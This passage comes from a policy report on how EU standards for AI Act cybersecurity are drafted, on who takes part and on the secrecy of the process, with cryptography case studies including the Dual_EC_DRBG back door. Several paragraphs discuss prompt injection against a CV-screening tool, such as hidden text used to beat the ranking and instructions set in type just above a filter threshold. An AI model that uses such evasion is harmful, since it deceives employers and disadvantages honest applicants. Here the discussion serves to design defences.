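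Another objection is that non-experts add little. ANEC and BEUC partly concede this. They estimate that an organisation would need three full-time AI experts just to follow the AI Act standards, and write that few people understand both AI and standardisation and are willing to represent civil society. A representative without that knowledge could spend most meetings trying to follow the discussion.

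But some useful knowledge isn't technical. ANEC says it led the work that revised EN 60335, a series of safety standards for household appliances such as toasters and vacuum cleaners, to provide for safe use by children, older people and people with disabilities. Appliance hazards are easier to explain than prompt injection, but this is still a plausible example of how a consumer group can tell engineers who will use a product and what might go wrong.

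A disability organisation could do something similar for the hiring tool. An applicant may make a CV accessible to blind readers by adding image descriptions, which a screen reader speaks aloud but which do not appear on the page. A filter that compares the visible text with all the text in the file might flag these descriptions as an attack. A security engineer could easily overlook the problem, and fixing it would make the filter more accurate as well as fairer.

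Civil society organisations worry that they can take part in writing standards without influencing them. ANEC and BEUC distinguish "access" from "effective participation" and complain that civil society's views often go unheeded. If a charity attends every meeting but loses every argument, the committee can still mention its presence when presenting the standard. But if the charity stays away to avoid this, perhaps nobody will speak for the people it represents.

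This dilemma has no fully satisfactory solution. An Annex III organisation can at least file a formal opinion against a draft, which makes it harder for others to cite the organisation's presence as approval. The task group's own definition of inclusiveness also requires that participants' concerns be "duly considered", which can't be determined from attendance figures.

Civil society groups may have some effect even from a weak position. CEPS notes that governments excluded them from drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, reportedly at the request of the United States. Governments probably would not have done this if the groups' presence had made no difference, although the groups may have been inconvenient without changing the text.

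### What three encryption standards show

The argument that civil society improves the quality of standards is hard to test for AI security, because the first harmonised standard is still a draft. Cryptography has a longer record, which includes a standard with a probable back door, another with a deliberately weakened cipher, and a proposal that experts rejected.

#### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to create keys. If an attacker can predict those numbers, even a strong cipher offers no protection. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had promoted.

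The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Someone who knows a point on the curve and the result of multiplying it by a number cannot feasibly find the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *s*Q and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its random output. It then calculates *s*P and uses a coordinate of that as its next secret.

An attacker who chose the points could know a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. The output omits 16 bits of the coordinate, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities to recover *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which contains the generator's next secret. From then on, the attacker can predict all its output. The NSA supplied the points in NIST's standard without publicly explaining how it had chosen them.

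Outsiders found flaws in the method early. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed in March 2006 that its output was not quite random, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven published a stronger result in May. NIST kept the method anyway. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that the method could contain a back door. Two insiders had described this danger even earlier, in a 2005 patent application. They were cryptographers at Certicom, a Canadian company that took part in related standards work.

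NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after newspapers had reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It removed the method from its recommendations the following year. An outside panel then urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself. Bart Preneel, a member of the panel, later signed the ENISA advisory group's opinion on AI.

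Academics and company experts found the fault without consumer or rights organisations, so the case supports opening standards to independent specialists. It also shows that criticism may achieve little if the body in charge can ignore it, since NIST issued its warning six years after the conference demonstration.

The comparison with AI has limits. JTC 21's draft describes a process rather than a single algorithm, and there is no sign that anyone has planted a weakness in it. A mathematician also could not prove that a limit for acceptable risk is wrong the way Shumow and Ferguson could demonstrate a back door. But it is reasonable to ask who chose an unexplained number in an AI standard, and why.

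#### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a radio system that ETSI standardised in the 1990s. Police forces and ambulance services in many countries use it, as do some operators of railways and power grids. ETSI kept TETRA's encryption algorithms secret and gave them only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements.

Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the algorithms from a radio and published their findings in July 2023. One cipher, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key, but a hidden step reduced it to 32 bits. An ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit keys in minutes, while trying about 1.2 × 10²⁴ 80-bit keys was out of its reach.

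The researchers called this a back door. ETSI rejected the term and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Later that year, it decided to publish the algorithms.

Outsiders found this fault too, but civil society played a part. NLnet, a Dutch non-profit foundation, paid independent specialists to examine a finished product, and neither the foundation nor the researchers needed a seat on ETSI's committee.

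TETRA is also good evidence that a technical parameter can reflect a political choice. If ETSI's explanation is right, someone weighed governments' wish to restrict strong encryption against the security of radio users abroad, and the result was a 32-bit key. Many of those users had no way of knowing this. A users' representative on the committee might have objected, though a confidentiality agreement could have stopped them from warning anyone else.

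For AI, the case mainly shows the danger of secret technical content. It is less relevant to a standard such as prEN 18282, whose requirements anyone can buy and read. A public standard may still set a poor limit, and publication alone would not give applicants any influence over it.

#### Simon and Speck

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The American delegation proposed them as an ISO/IEC standard. According to a 2017 Reuters report, delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. They worried that the NSA might be concealing a weakness in the ciphers.

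The NSA offered to withdraw all but the strongest versions, but critics still found its explanations of the design inadequate, and the committee dropped the proposal in 2018. The main opponents were specialists in the national delegations, including Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer at KU Leuven who represented Belgium. As rivals and sceptics within the process, they could persuade national bodies that had votes.

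The independent experts who objected had not found a way to break the full ciphers, so the committee may have refused a good design. Later in 2018, another ISO/IEC committee adopted both cipher families for radio tags, the small chips that identify goods. The case shows that independent experts can stop a proposal if they have allies with votes, but not that the refusal improved security. A group that loses in one committee may also succeed in another.

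#### Experts and affected people

The three cases support the argument from quality for including independent security experts. Their closest counterparts in JTC 21's Working Group 5 would be academic specialists in attacks on AI and people from organisations such as OWASP. The cases offer much less support for including a job-seekers' charity, whose main contribution would be its views on which losses count and how many are acceptable. Only the TETRA case involves a comparable choice, and nobody knows how the committee would have treated an objection from users.

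Three famous controversies are also a biased sample, because standards that work well rarely make the news. One well-known success supports the same conclusion. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now the most widely used cipher of its kind, in an open competition from 1997 to 2000. Cryptographers from around the world tried to break each other's proposals, and a Belgian design won. But the participants were again experts, so the competition's success does not show whether consumer or labour groups improve a standard.

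### Leaving values to legislators

ANEC and BEUC raise a different challenge to the democratic argument. They agree that the AI Act leaves standards bodies with a large margin for interpreting the law, but they don't think wider participation is enough. They say the EU's standardisation law should forbid harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It should also bar these standards from covering religion, ideology and matters for employers and trade unions to negotiate. The two organisations cite DIN 820-1, the German standards body's own rules on standardisation, as a possible model.

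Some argue that standards bodies have neither the democratic legitimacy nor the expertise to make rules for everything in society. Under their proposal, legislators would have to define a law's requirements precisely before it could rely on harmonised standards. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would examine each proposal to ensure it did not delegate lawmaking.

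Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius support this view with a constitutional argument, although their main concern is whether the delegation is lawful. The *Meroni* judgments of 1958 concerned a scrap metal scheme that a European authority had left to private bodies. The Court of Justice allowed the delegation of clearly defined executive powers but not of wide discretion. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that if standards bodies in effect make rules about fundamental rights, the Commission may be unlawfully delegating its power to them. They warn that the Act "might plant a constitutional bomb" under the whole system of harmonised standards.

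If the objection based on *Meroni* is right, giving charities more seats would not solve the problem, because the objection concerns who holds the power, not whom they consult. Participation might even make things worse by giving legislators an excuse to leave difficult decisions to a committee that looks representative. But the legal danger is uncertain. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* treats delegation to standards bodies as a common tool that the Court of Justice recognises, though it also questions whether this is enough for AI.

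Others share the doubts about competence. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) assesses the law from the standpoint of ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought which holds that the state should set firm rules for markets and limit private power. It warns that industry may capture the bodies meant to regulate it, and questions whether CEN or CENELEC can resolve politically sensitive issues. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours more participation but thinks participation is unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance that the Act's requirements need. It therefore also suggests that the Commission write common specifications and that a new benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

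Ho-Dac (2023) argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that many AI systems count as high-risk because they may infringe fundamental rights, so a standard meant to reduce the risk has to take those rights into account. In her view, harmonised standards support the law, so this is not a retreat by legislators. She also thinks engineers can learn from the standards what fundamental rights mean for their work. Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on the French AI standards committee, accepts that some criticism of the process is valid.

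ANEC and BEUC want to stop standards bodies from defining rights, while Ho-Dac wants them to consider rights that the law has already defined. A standard could satisfy both sides by requiring a provider to assess whether its security filter excludes disabled applicants, while leaving the definition of equality to the law.

For cybersecurity, the proposed ban would probably change little. No heading in prEN 18282 refers to dignity or equality, and a committee could avoid interpreting any right while still deciding, in effect, how many applicants may lose an interview because of an attack. The Commission already tells drafters, in its checklist, to avoid interpreting legal requirements, but they cannot write a test for the "appropriate" protection that Article 15 requires without some idea of what is appropriate.

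Legislators could do part of this work by requiring providers to count harm to applicants and patients as well as to themselves, and by stating in the law who sets the limit for acceptable risk. They could hardly set a separate limit on attack success rates for every recruitment tool and insulin pump, and any figure might soon be out of date. The Commission could set such limits in common specifications. Its officials answer to the public more directly than a standards committee does, but they would still need someone to tell them how an attack affects people.

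ANEC and BEUC accept that some value choices will remain. They write that standardisation will never be "fully shielded" from societal issues, and in the same paper they ask for stronger rights for civil society in drafting standards. A more precise law would mainly leave fewer questions for the committee. If it required the maker of the hiring tool to count a lost interview as a harm, the charity's one expert would no longer have to argue that point in Working Group 5 and could concentrate on how many lost interviews are too many.

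## Who may see the drafts, the minutes and the finished standards

The job-seekers' charity needs to read the draft clause on lost interviews before it can argue about how many are too many. It can read the draft for about two months, in some countries for free. If it loses the argument, it will want to know who opposed it and who pays them, but it has almost no way of finding out who said what in the committee. A rejected applicant may later want to check what the standard required of the hiring tool's maker, and will probably get the finished text because the EU's highest court has ruled that the public may see it.

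### The finished text

In 2018 two non-profits that campaign for free access to the law, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. Under the EU's regulation on public access to documents, an institution must withhold a document if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The Commission refused the request on this ground, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the refusal in 2021.

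On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. Under its earlier James Elliott judgment, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The EU treaties name the rule of law as a founding value, and the Court reasoned that people cannot know their rights and duties unless they can freely read the law. It added that people protected by a law should be able to check whether those bound by it are complying. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the Commission could not withhold the standards to protect the standards bodies' sales.

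For AI, the point about protected people may matter more than the point about duties. The maker of the hiring tool would buy the standard anyway as a business expense. But an applicant who suspects that someone used hidden text to beat the ranking would be unlikely to pay over a hundred euros to learn what the company should have done about it.

The judgment covers only standards that the Commission has cited. Since October 2026 that has included EN 18286 on quality management, but the judgment will not cover the cybersecurity standard until the Commission cites it too. The Court also left open whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, so an applicant who obtains a copy might still infringe copyright by posting it online. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but under the access regulation it does so only when someone requests them. It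 has 15 working days to answer each request, or longer in some cases.

ISO and IEC went to the General Court in late 2024 to challenge the Commission's release of harmonised standards based on their texts. They sell the same texts worldwide, so a free copy in Europe can cost them sales elsewhere. The case matters well beyond AI because many European standards cited in support of EU law copy ISO or IEC texts. If the two organisations became reluctant to share their work, European committees would have to write more standards from scratch. In October 2026, Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, still listed access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU regulation, among the system's problems. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software. The cybersecurity draft is less exposed to the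 dispute than most, since it is a European project.

The Commission now wants to put free access into legislation. Guillaume Roty, who heads its standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that, according to the Court, standards should be "public, free, and accessible". The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, included the remark in its highlights of the event. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation on 6 October. Dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree. If they do, the applicant could look up the company's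 duties without filing a request, but still couldn't see the company's own records of how it met them.

### The draft

Anyone may comment on a draft European standard during the public enquiry, but a copy can be expensive. DIN, the German standards body, sells the 57-page English version of CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft as a download for €149.80 including tax. A paper copy costs €191.70.

In Finland, people who registered with the national body's comment service could read CEN's draft online, propose changes and say whether they thought it should become a standard. The Finnish page shows no charge. DIN and the British body BSI also generally let registered users read drafts online for free while comments are open, so the German price mainly affects people who want to keep a copy or read the draft after comments close. The Lithuanian page for CEN-CENELEC's draft gives the scope but no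 price.

€140 is a small expense for an organisation that already pays an expert, but the total grows if the charity has to look at several drafts to find the clauses that concern applicants. The Commission's request covers ten areas, and if each produced one draft at the same price, all ten would cost €1,400. Copyright would also normally stop the charity from sharing its copy with the job-seekers whose views it wants.

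Timing is a bigger obstacle than price. Free access to the draft usually ends with the comment period, just as the working group starts changing the text. The revisions are internal documents again, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether the "objective criteria" for judging defences are still in the clauses.

In its report on how it applied the 2012 regulation, CEN (2026) writes that the European Commission and the secretariat of EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) have permanent access to its drafts.

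The October proposal could make the public enquiry shorter or less useful. EUbusiness reports that the Commission expects the proposal to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The consumer organisation ANEC supports the revision but insists, in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, that faster procedures must not weaken transparency. A committee can save time in many places without shortening the enquiry, but two months is already short for a charity that has to find a security expert, read the draft and consult its members.

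### The minutes and the names

CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations, which are public, state that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Experts also assign CEN-CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. They may still use their own contributions as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. So the charity's expert could probably publish their proposed wording on lost interviews, but not the editor's written answer.

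The code of conduct that CEN-CENELEC presents at the start of every meeting covers what people say. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of others without prior consent. This rule alone would let them name people whose statements the minutes record. But the minutes are also internal, so in practice the charity's expert could report back that "an expert" had opposed the proposal, but not that this expert worked for a company selling hiring tools.

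In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes and the list of members are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, and that copyright and the protection of personal data prevent their wider release. It added that anyone who wants to see them can register with a national body and ask to take part. A charity with an expert to spare could do this. It would help a journalist much less, because even one who gained access to the minutes would be bound by the same confidentiality rules.

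The public gets summaries instead. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. CEN-CENELEC told the Ombudsman that these efforts go beyond what is customary for other standards, which is probably true. But ETUC reminds readers in its newsletter that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

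### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Before it complained, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission on 12 May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles quality and risk management. The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department did not "receive agendas and minutes directly" and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

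The word "directly" matters because five officials in the AI Office and a few others can log in to JTC 21's folders on the platform where CEN-CENELEC stores the minutes. The access regulation covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. Whether that includes a document officials can open on someone else's server is debatable. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its answer but did not, so nobody had to decide the question.

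The answer on affiliations is easier to accept because the platform records only which national body appointed an expert. However, the member list also includes contact details, and a work email address often shows who the expert's employer is.

By then, Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that the European Commission plays a central role in producing them, and that the process must therefore be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. It made four demands, which the Commission answered in February 2026.

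| Demand | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the affiliations of the experts | It has no such list, and the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need an assessment |
| Make consultants declare their interests and name their clients | The rules for its own expert groups do not suit standardisation |
| Publish minutes and working documents | It must refuse access, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests |
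| Improve the balance of interests | Industry has a central role, and the EU already funds other groups and encourages public authorities to join |

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, since the standards are supposed to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

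In its reply on minutes and working papers, the Commission relied on its argument that drafts are not yet part of EU law. Minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law either, so it concluded that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment creates no public interest in releasing them. That may be a fair reading of the judgment, but the access regulation does not limit the public interest to access to law. There could also be a public interest in knowing who influenced a future rule, which the Commission did not really address.

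The Commission rejected the rules for its expert groups as a model mainly because those groups advise it on policy and legislation, whereas CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that decide their own procedures. It also objected that a ban on conflicts of interest would shut out AI companies, but its own 2016 rules for expert groups weaken that objection. Under those rules, the duty to declare conflicts applies to people appointed in a personal capacity to act independently. Companies can be members as organisations and openly represent their own interests if they sign up to the EU's transparency register. JTC 21 could likewise list an expert as a Microsoft employee without excluding anyone.

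On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president again. She was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but she was not satisfied with the position on transparency. She noted that the Court had not ruled on whether an overriding public interest might require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her team was to meet Commission officials before 16 June to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for such documents and whether it had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

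Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, she encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to get the standards organisations to open up their procedures. She also made a series of suggestions for doing so, which the summary does not list. The headline of the Ombudsman's news item two days later, "Commission asked to enhance transparency", sounds more forceful than the summary.

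Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost on its main claim, that the Commission was failing in its duties, but Anjinho shared much of its concern about secrecy. Her suggestions are among the mildest measures open to an Ombudsman. If she had found maladministration, she could have made a formal recommendation. The Commission would have had to answer it in detail, but even that would not have been binding. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are not EU institutions.

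The Commission could act on the decision when it extends its standardisation request, which it will probably have to do by the end of February 2027. In return for the extension, it could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. They are free to refuse the standardisation request, but they would then be giving up several years of work to avoid disclosing the experts' employers.

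### Whether the secrecy is justified

National standards bodies finance part of their work by selling documents. If they lost that income, they might raise their membership fees, which already deter some charities. This is a serious argument against giving away every standard and late draft, since many readers can use a nearly finished draft instead of the standard. It hardly applies to minutes or attendance lists, which nobody sells. In February 2026 the Commission wrote only that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed", so it does not seem to have estimated the loss.

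One way to limit the loss is to let the public read standards only on a website. Many companies would probably still pay for a copy, because engineers who work with a standard every day want to search it, annotate it and share it with colleagues.

Secrecy can also make people more candid. An engineer might admit in a closed meeting that their company's filter misses one attack in ten, and the group could then write a better requirement. In a public meeting the engineer would probably keep quiet. People also find it easier to give up a position if nobody outside the group knows they held it.

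But experts from rival companies also negotiate in the open at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It discusses drafts on public mailing lists, publishes minutes and charges nothing for its documents. When it was writing TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects much web traffic, academics analysed the drafts and found that one proposed feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user. The group changed the design before publication. This doesn't prove that people are equally frank on a public list, since they can still make deals in private. Company engineers also do much of the work there, so openness alone would not give the charity an expert.

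JTC 21 could publish minutes that record each decision and the reasons for it without naming speakers, which would keep most of the benefit of candour. Keeping a consultant's client list secret, however, doesn't make the consultant more candid with the other experts, who may not know who the clients are either.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice bear on the privacy of experts. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), the Court let the Commission black out the names of some people who had attended a meeting about beer imports, because the company requesting the names had not shown why it needed them. In *ClientEarth* (2015), it ruled against the European Food Safety Authority, which had refused to reveal which outside expert had made which comment on draft guidance about pesticides. The Court held that people needed this information to check the experts' impartiality, given widespread suspicion about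 links with industry. That reasoning fits JTC 21 quite well, though the food authority is an EU agency and held the documents itself. If privacy is the only concern, JTC 21 could name the organisations but not the people.

Making a security standard like prEN 18282 freely available would give attackers little help. The draft sets out types of attack that OWASP and NIST already describe in free publications, and defences against them. It does not list the flaws of particular products, and attackers can already buy it from DIN for €140, like anyone else. Neither the Commission nor CEN-CENELEC argued in their written replies to the Ombudsman that openness would help attackers. Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The TETRA radio ciphers were kept secret,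 contrary to this principle, and a weakness in one of them stayed hidden from its users for decades.

Some details deserve protection. If a standard told companies to flag any text in a CV smaller than two points, an applicant could hide instructions in slightly larger type. Publishing the test attacks would help applicants who want to avoid the filter and developers who want to pass the test without making the tool safer. The committee can avoid both problems by publishing the method and leaving exact settings and test files to providers and assessors. Minutes may occasionally mention a flaw that a company has not yet fixed, and the committee could hold back that passage until the company fixes it.

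None of this is a reason to hide the attack success rate that the standard allows, which is the figure that matters most to the charity. An attacker who learns that the rate is 3% still doesn't know which attacks will work.

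## Ways to widen participation and what they have achieved

The job-seekers' charity lacks money, technical knowledge and a vote, and it has only brief access to the drafts. No single reform would solve all four problems. Past efforts have produced newsletters, training days and seats, but it is hard to find a clause in a standard that they changed.

### Help for newcomers to JTC 21

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness tries to help people who don't know what the committee is working on or how to join in. Its newsletter, which began in January 2024, lists the drafts in progress, the stage each has reached and the dates of public enquiries. It costs little because ETUC provides the secretariat. The group reported just over 100 subscribers in an early article on CEN-CENELEC's website, and there were about five times as many by early 2026. The projects are confidential, so a reader could learn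 in December 2025 that Working Group 5 was rewriting the cybersecurity draft, but not which clauses it was changing.

The task group has also put outsiders in touch with the people who write the standards. In February 2025 it held a webinar on the risk-management standard with the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative. According to SFS's event page, *Implementing the EU AI Act through standards*, the webinar would discuss how to bring in more civil society input and protect equality and human rights. On 22 April the two hosts held an online workshop. ETUC reports that the project editors presented the standard's structure there and selected civil society groups gave their views. Editors propose the answers to comments, so a short conversation with one may help the charity more than a year of newsletters. However, the workshop was by invitation only, and the charity would have needed to know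 the hosts.

The group also planned to propose indicators for each working group to measure its own inclusiveness. According to ETUC, the group presented its survey of the committee's members and a series of proposals in November 2025. A good indicator would be how many comments from consumer, labour and rights groups each working group accepted, and which clauses those comments changed. The editors already answer every comment, so the count would take little extra work.

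### Training and paying experts

ANEC's task force on AI addresses the shortage of consumer experts in the national committees that vote. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes nine experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and spoke with staff from the Commission's AI Office and CEN-CENELEC. They were to join their national AI committees and help ANEC's existing experts draft comments for use there.

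This is a sensible place to spend a small budget. The eight countries have more than a third of the population of the 34 that vote, so their positions have a lot of influence. But in each committee, one new consumer expert may face dozens of company employees. The money came from a private foundation programme, the European AI & Society Fund, and the task force was set to run only until the end of 2025, five months before the cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry.

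ANEC also ran a training session on 3 October 2025, and its planned results included a checklist for testing draft standards against fundamental rights. A small organisation could use such a checklist during the enquiry even if it had not followed the drafting. The checklist would probably help the charity notice that a note on cybersecurity risk mentions only harm to an organisation, but it would be less useful for choosing between an attack success rate of 1% and one of 5%.

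The EU's StandICT.eu programme gives grants to individuals who work on digital standards. The grants have usually been no more than about €10,000. If an expert costs an organisation €80,000 a year, a €10,000 grant pays for six or seven weeks of work, which is enough to prepare comments on one draft but not to follow a working group for two years. The programme reaches people with influence over the text, since the head of Working Group 5 has a profile on its website. But it selects applicants for their expertise in standards and technology, which gives an academic or a consultant a better chance than someone who advises job-seekers.

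### The search for a changed clause

There seems to be no public record that the task group, ANEC's task force, 5Rights, Equinet or Algorithm Audit got a clause changed in a JTC 21 draft. The drafts and the answers to comments are confidential, so some of these groups may well have had a clause changed without outsiders knowing.

Civil society may have influenced two passages in the draft standards. The risk-management draft, which came out a year after the workshop with its editors, explicitly considers vulnerable people. However, the drafters would have needed such a passage anyway, because Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups. The quality-management draft has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, but either a rights group or a Commission official could have proposed it.

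Non-profits have achieved more where they helped to write the text itself, as OWASP did with the cybersecurity draft and ANEC with the safety standards for household appliances. 5Rights had its greatest success outside JTC 21. In 2021 the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, issued a standard on digital services for children that is based, according to its title, on the "5Rights Principles". CEN and CENELEC later published a version as a workshop agreement, which needs no vote by the national bodies and gives no presumption of conformity.

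These cases suggest that a group has more effect if it brings a draft or is in charge of writing the text than if it comments on other people's wording. The comparison probably understates the effect of comments a little, since there is no public record of the successful ones. But for the charity, writing a half-page proposal with a security engineer on how to count lost interviews would probably be a better use of scarce money than attending every meeting.

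### Proposals for more money and stronger rights

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the EU fund more kinds of organisation, beyond those representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. It also proposed that the EU give more StandICT.eu grants to people from civil society, including members of national delegations, and pay for a central hub to help newcomers.

Extending the list of funded organisations would do the most for groups like Equinet, which have no automatic right to join working groups. A fifth organisation would cost just over €1 million a year if its grant matched the average of the four existing ones. Somebody would have to choose that organisation, and equality bodies, digital rights groups and patients' associations could all make a good case for funding.

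The task group and ANEC already do much of what the institute wanted the hub to do, and the French standards body AFNOR has been developing training for current and future members of JTC 21 with EU money. Before designing the course, AFNOR asked people about the obstacles they had met. A permanent hub would mainly add stability, because ANEC's AI projects have depended on temporary grants.

ANEC and BEUC's proposed "Standardisation Governance Act" would keep fundamental rights out of harmonised standards. It also contains more practical measures. The Commission could name additional civil society organisations in each standardisation request, and these would get free, direct access to the work if they contributed actively. For AI, the Commission could easily have done this by adding a few names to its 2025 request. Membership of national committees would be free, and the European stakeholder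 organisations would gain the right to chair a technical committee. The right to chair is less valuable than it sounds, because a chair has to be neutral and would need a colleague to argue the consumers' case.

The two organisations also want a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, with expertise in technology and many other fields, to help assess whether draft standards comply with EU law. ANEC repeated the idea in a position that CEN-CENELEC published, calling for a permanent multidisciplinary structure to replace the outside consultants who usually do this work. For AI, the Commission's own staff already make the assessment.

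This proposal may be the most likely to change the text of a standard. Working Group 5 comprehensively rewrote the cybersecurity draft after the Commission reviewed it in late 2025, and no consumer or labour group is known to have had a comparable effect. A reviewer who knew employment law could ask why the note on risk leaves out job applicants, and the drafters would have a strong reason to answer. The charity still wouldn't have a seat, but it could send its evidence to a public body.

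A report that ECOS led for the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission, looks at participation in ISO and IEC. Its simplest recommendation, which costs nothing, is that European national bodies should vote for the Annex III organisations, rather than abstain, when these organisations apply to join a committee. The forum also wants CEN and CENELEC to tell them early when an international committee is going to do work for an EU law, so that they can apply in time, and it asks the Commission to look for ways to fund the more expensive international meetings.

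None of this would affect the cybersecurity draft, but it could affect the logging standard, which ISO and IEC lead. If that standard encouraged detailed records of how each recruiter uses the hiring tool, ETUC would have good reason to object. It could comment during the European enquiry but would need an ally at the meeting where the international committee deals with the comments. The recommendations are voluntary and leave a legal gap. ECOS and its partners cite a legal opinion in which Eliantonio and Volpato found that the 2012 regulation sets no conditions for handing European work to an international body. ANEC and BEUC want the law to set such conditions.

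### The Commission's revision of the 2012 regulation

The Commission has now proposed to replace that regulation. The proposal followed an evaluation in July 2025 and a public consultation that autumn, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). A major motive was to set standards faster. KAN, a German body concerned with standards and safety at work, notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market.

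The proposal of 6 October 2026 would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure "effective participation" by civil society, small firms, academics and public authorities, according to EUbusiness. The current law requires the European organisations only to "encourage and facilitate" representation. Even with a stronger duty, standards bodies may be unable to ensure that charities have experts to send.

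ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a commentary from a Greek organisation for open technologies, explains that standards bodies would also have to publish a list of all interested parties that take part in developing each standard. This would provide much of the openness that the European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to secure. The charity could see which makers of hiring tools sit in Working Group 5, but it might not learn who pays a consultant, because a list can name a consultancy without naming its clients.

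The Commission could in future send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes this because many important software standards come from bodies that work openly but lack formal EU recognition. Adach expects open source communities to benefit significantly. Consumer groups may gain less, because the Annex III organisations have spent years securing their rights in CEN and CENELEC and might have to start again in each new body.

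Another change would let "interim deliverables" support conformity before the full standard is finished. The maker of the hiring tool might then follow an early document on prompt injection, which would protect applicants sooner. But unless these documents also go through a public enquiry, they could gain legal weight before the charity can read them.

The proposal is at an early stage, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it. The Swedish government sent it out for national consultation on 6 November, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). SMEunited, an association representing small firms, argued in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint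 position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms.

EU laws of this size often take well over a year to pass. CEN forecasts that the cybersecurity standard will appear in January 2027, so the new rules will probably come too late for its first edition and could help only when JTC 21 revises it.

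### Common specifications

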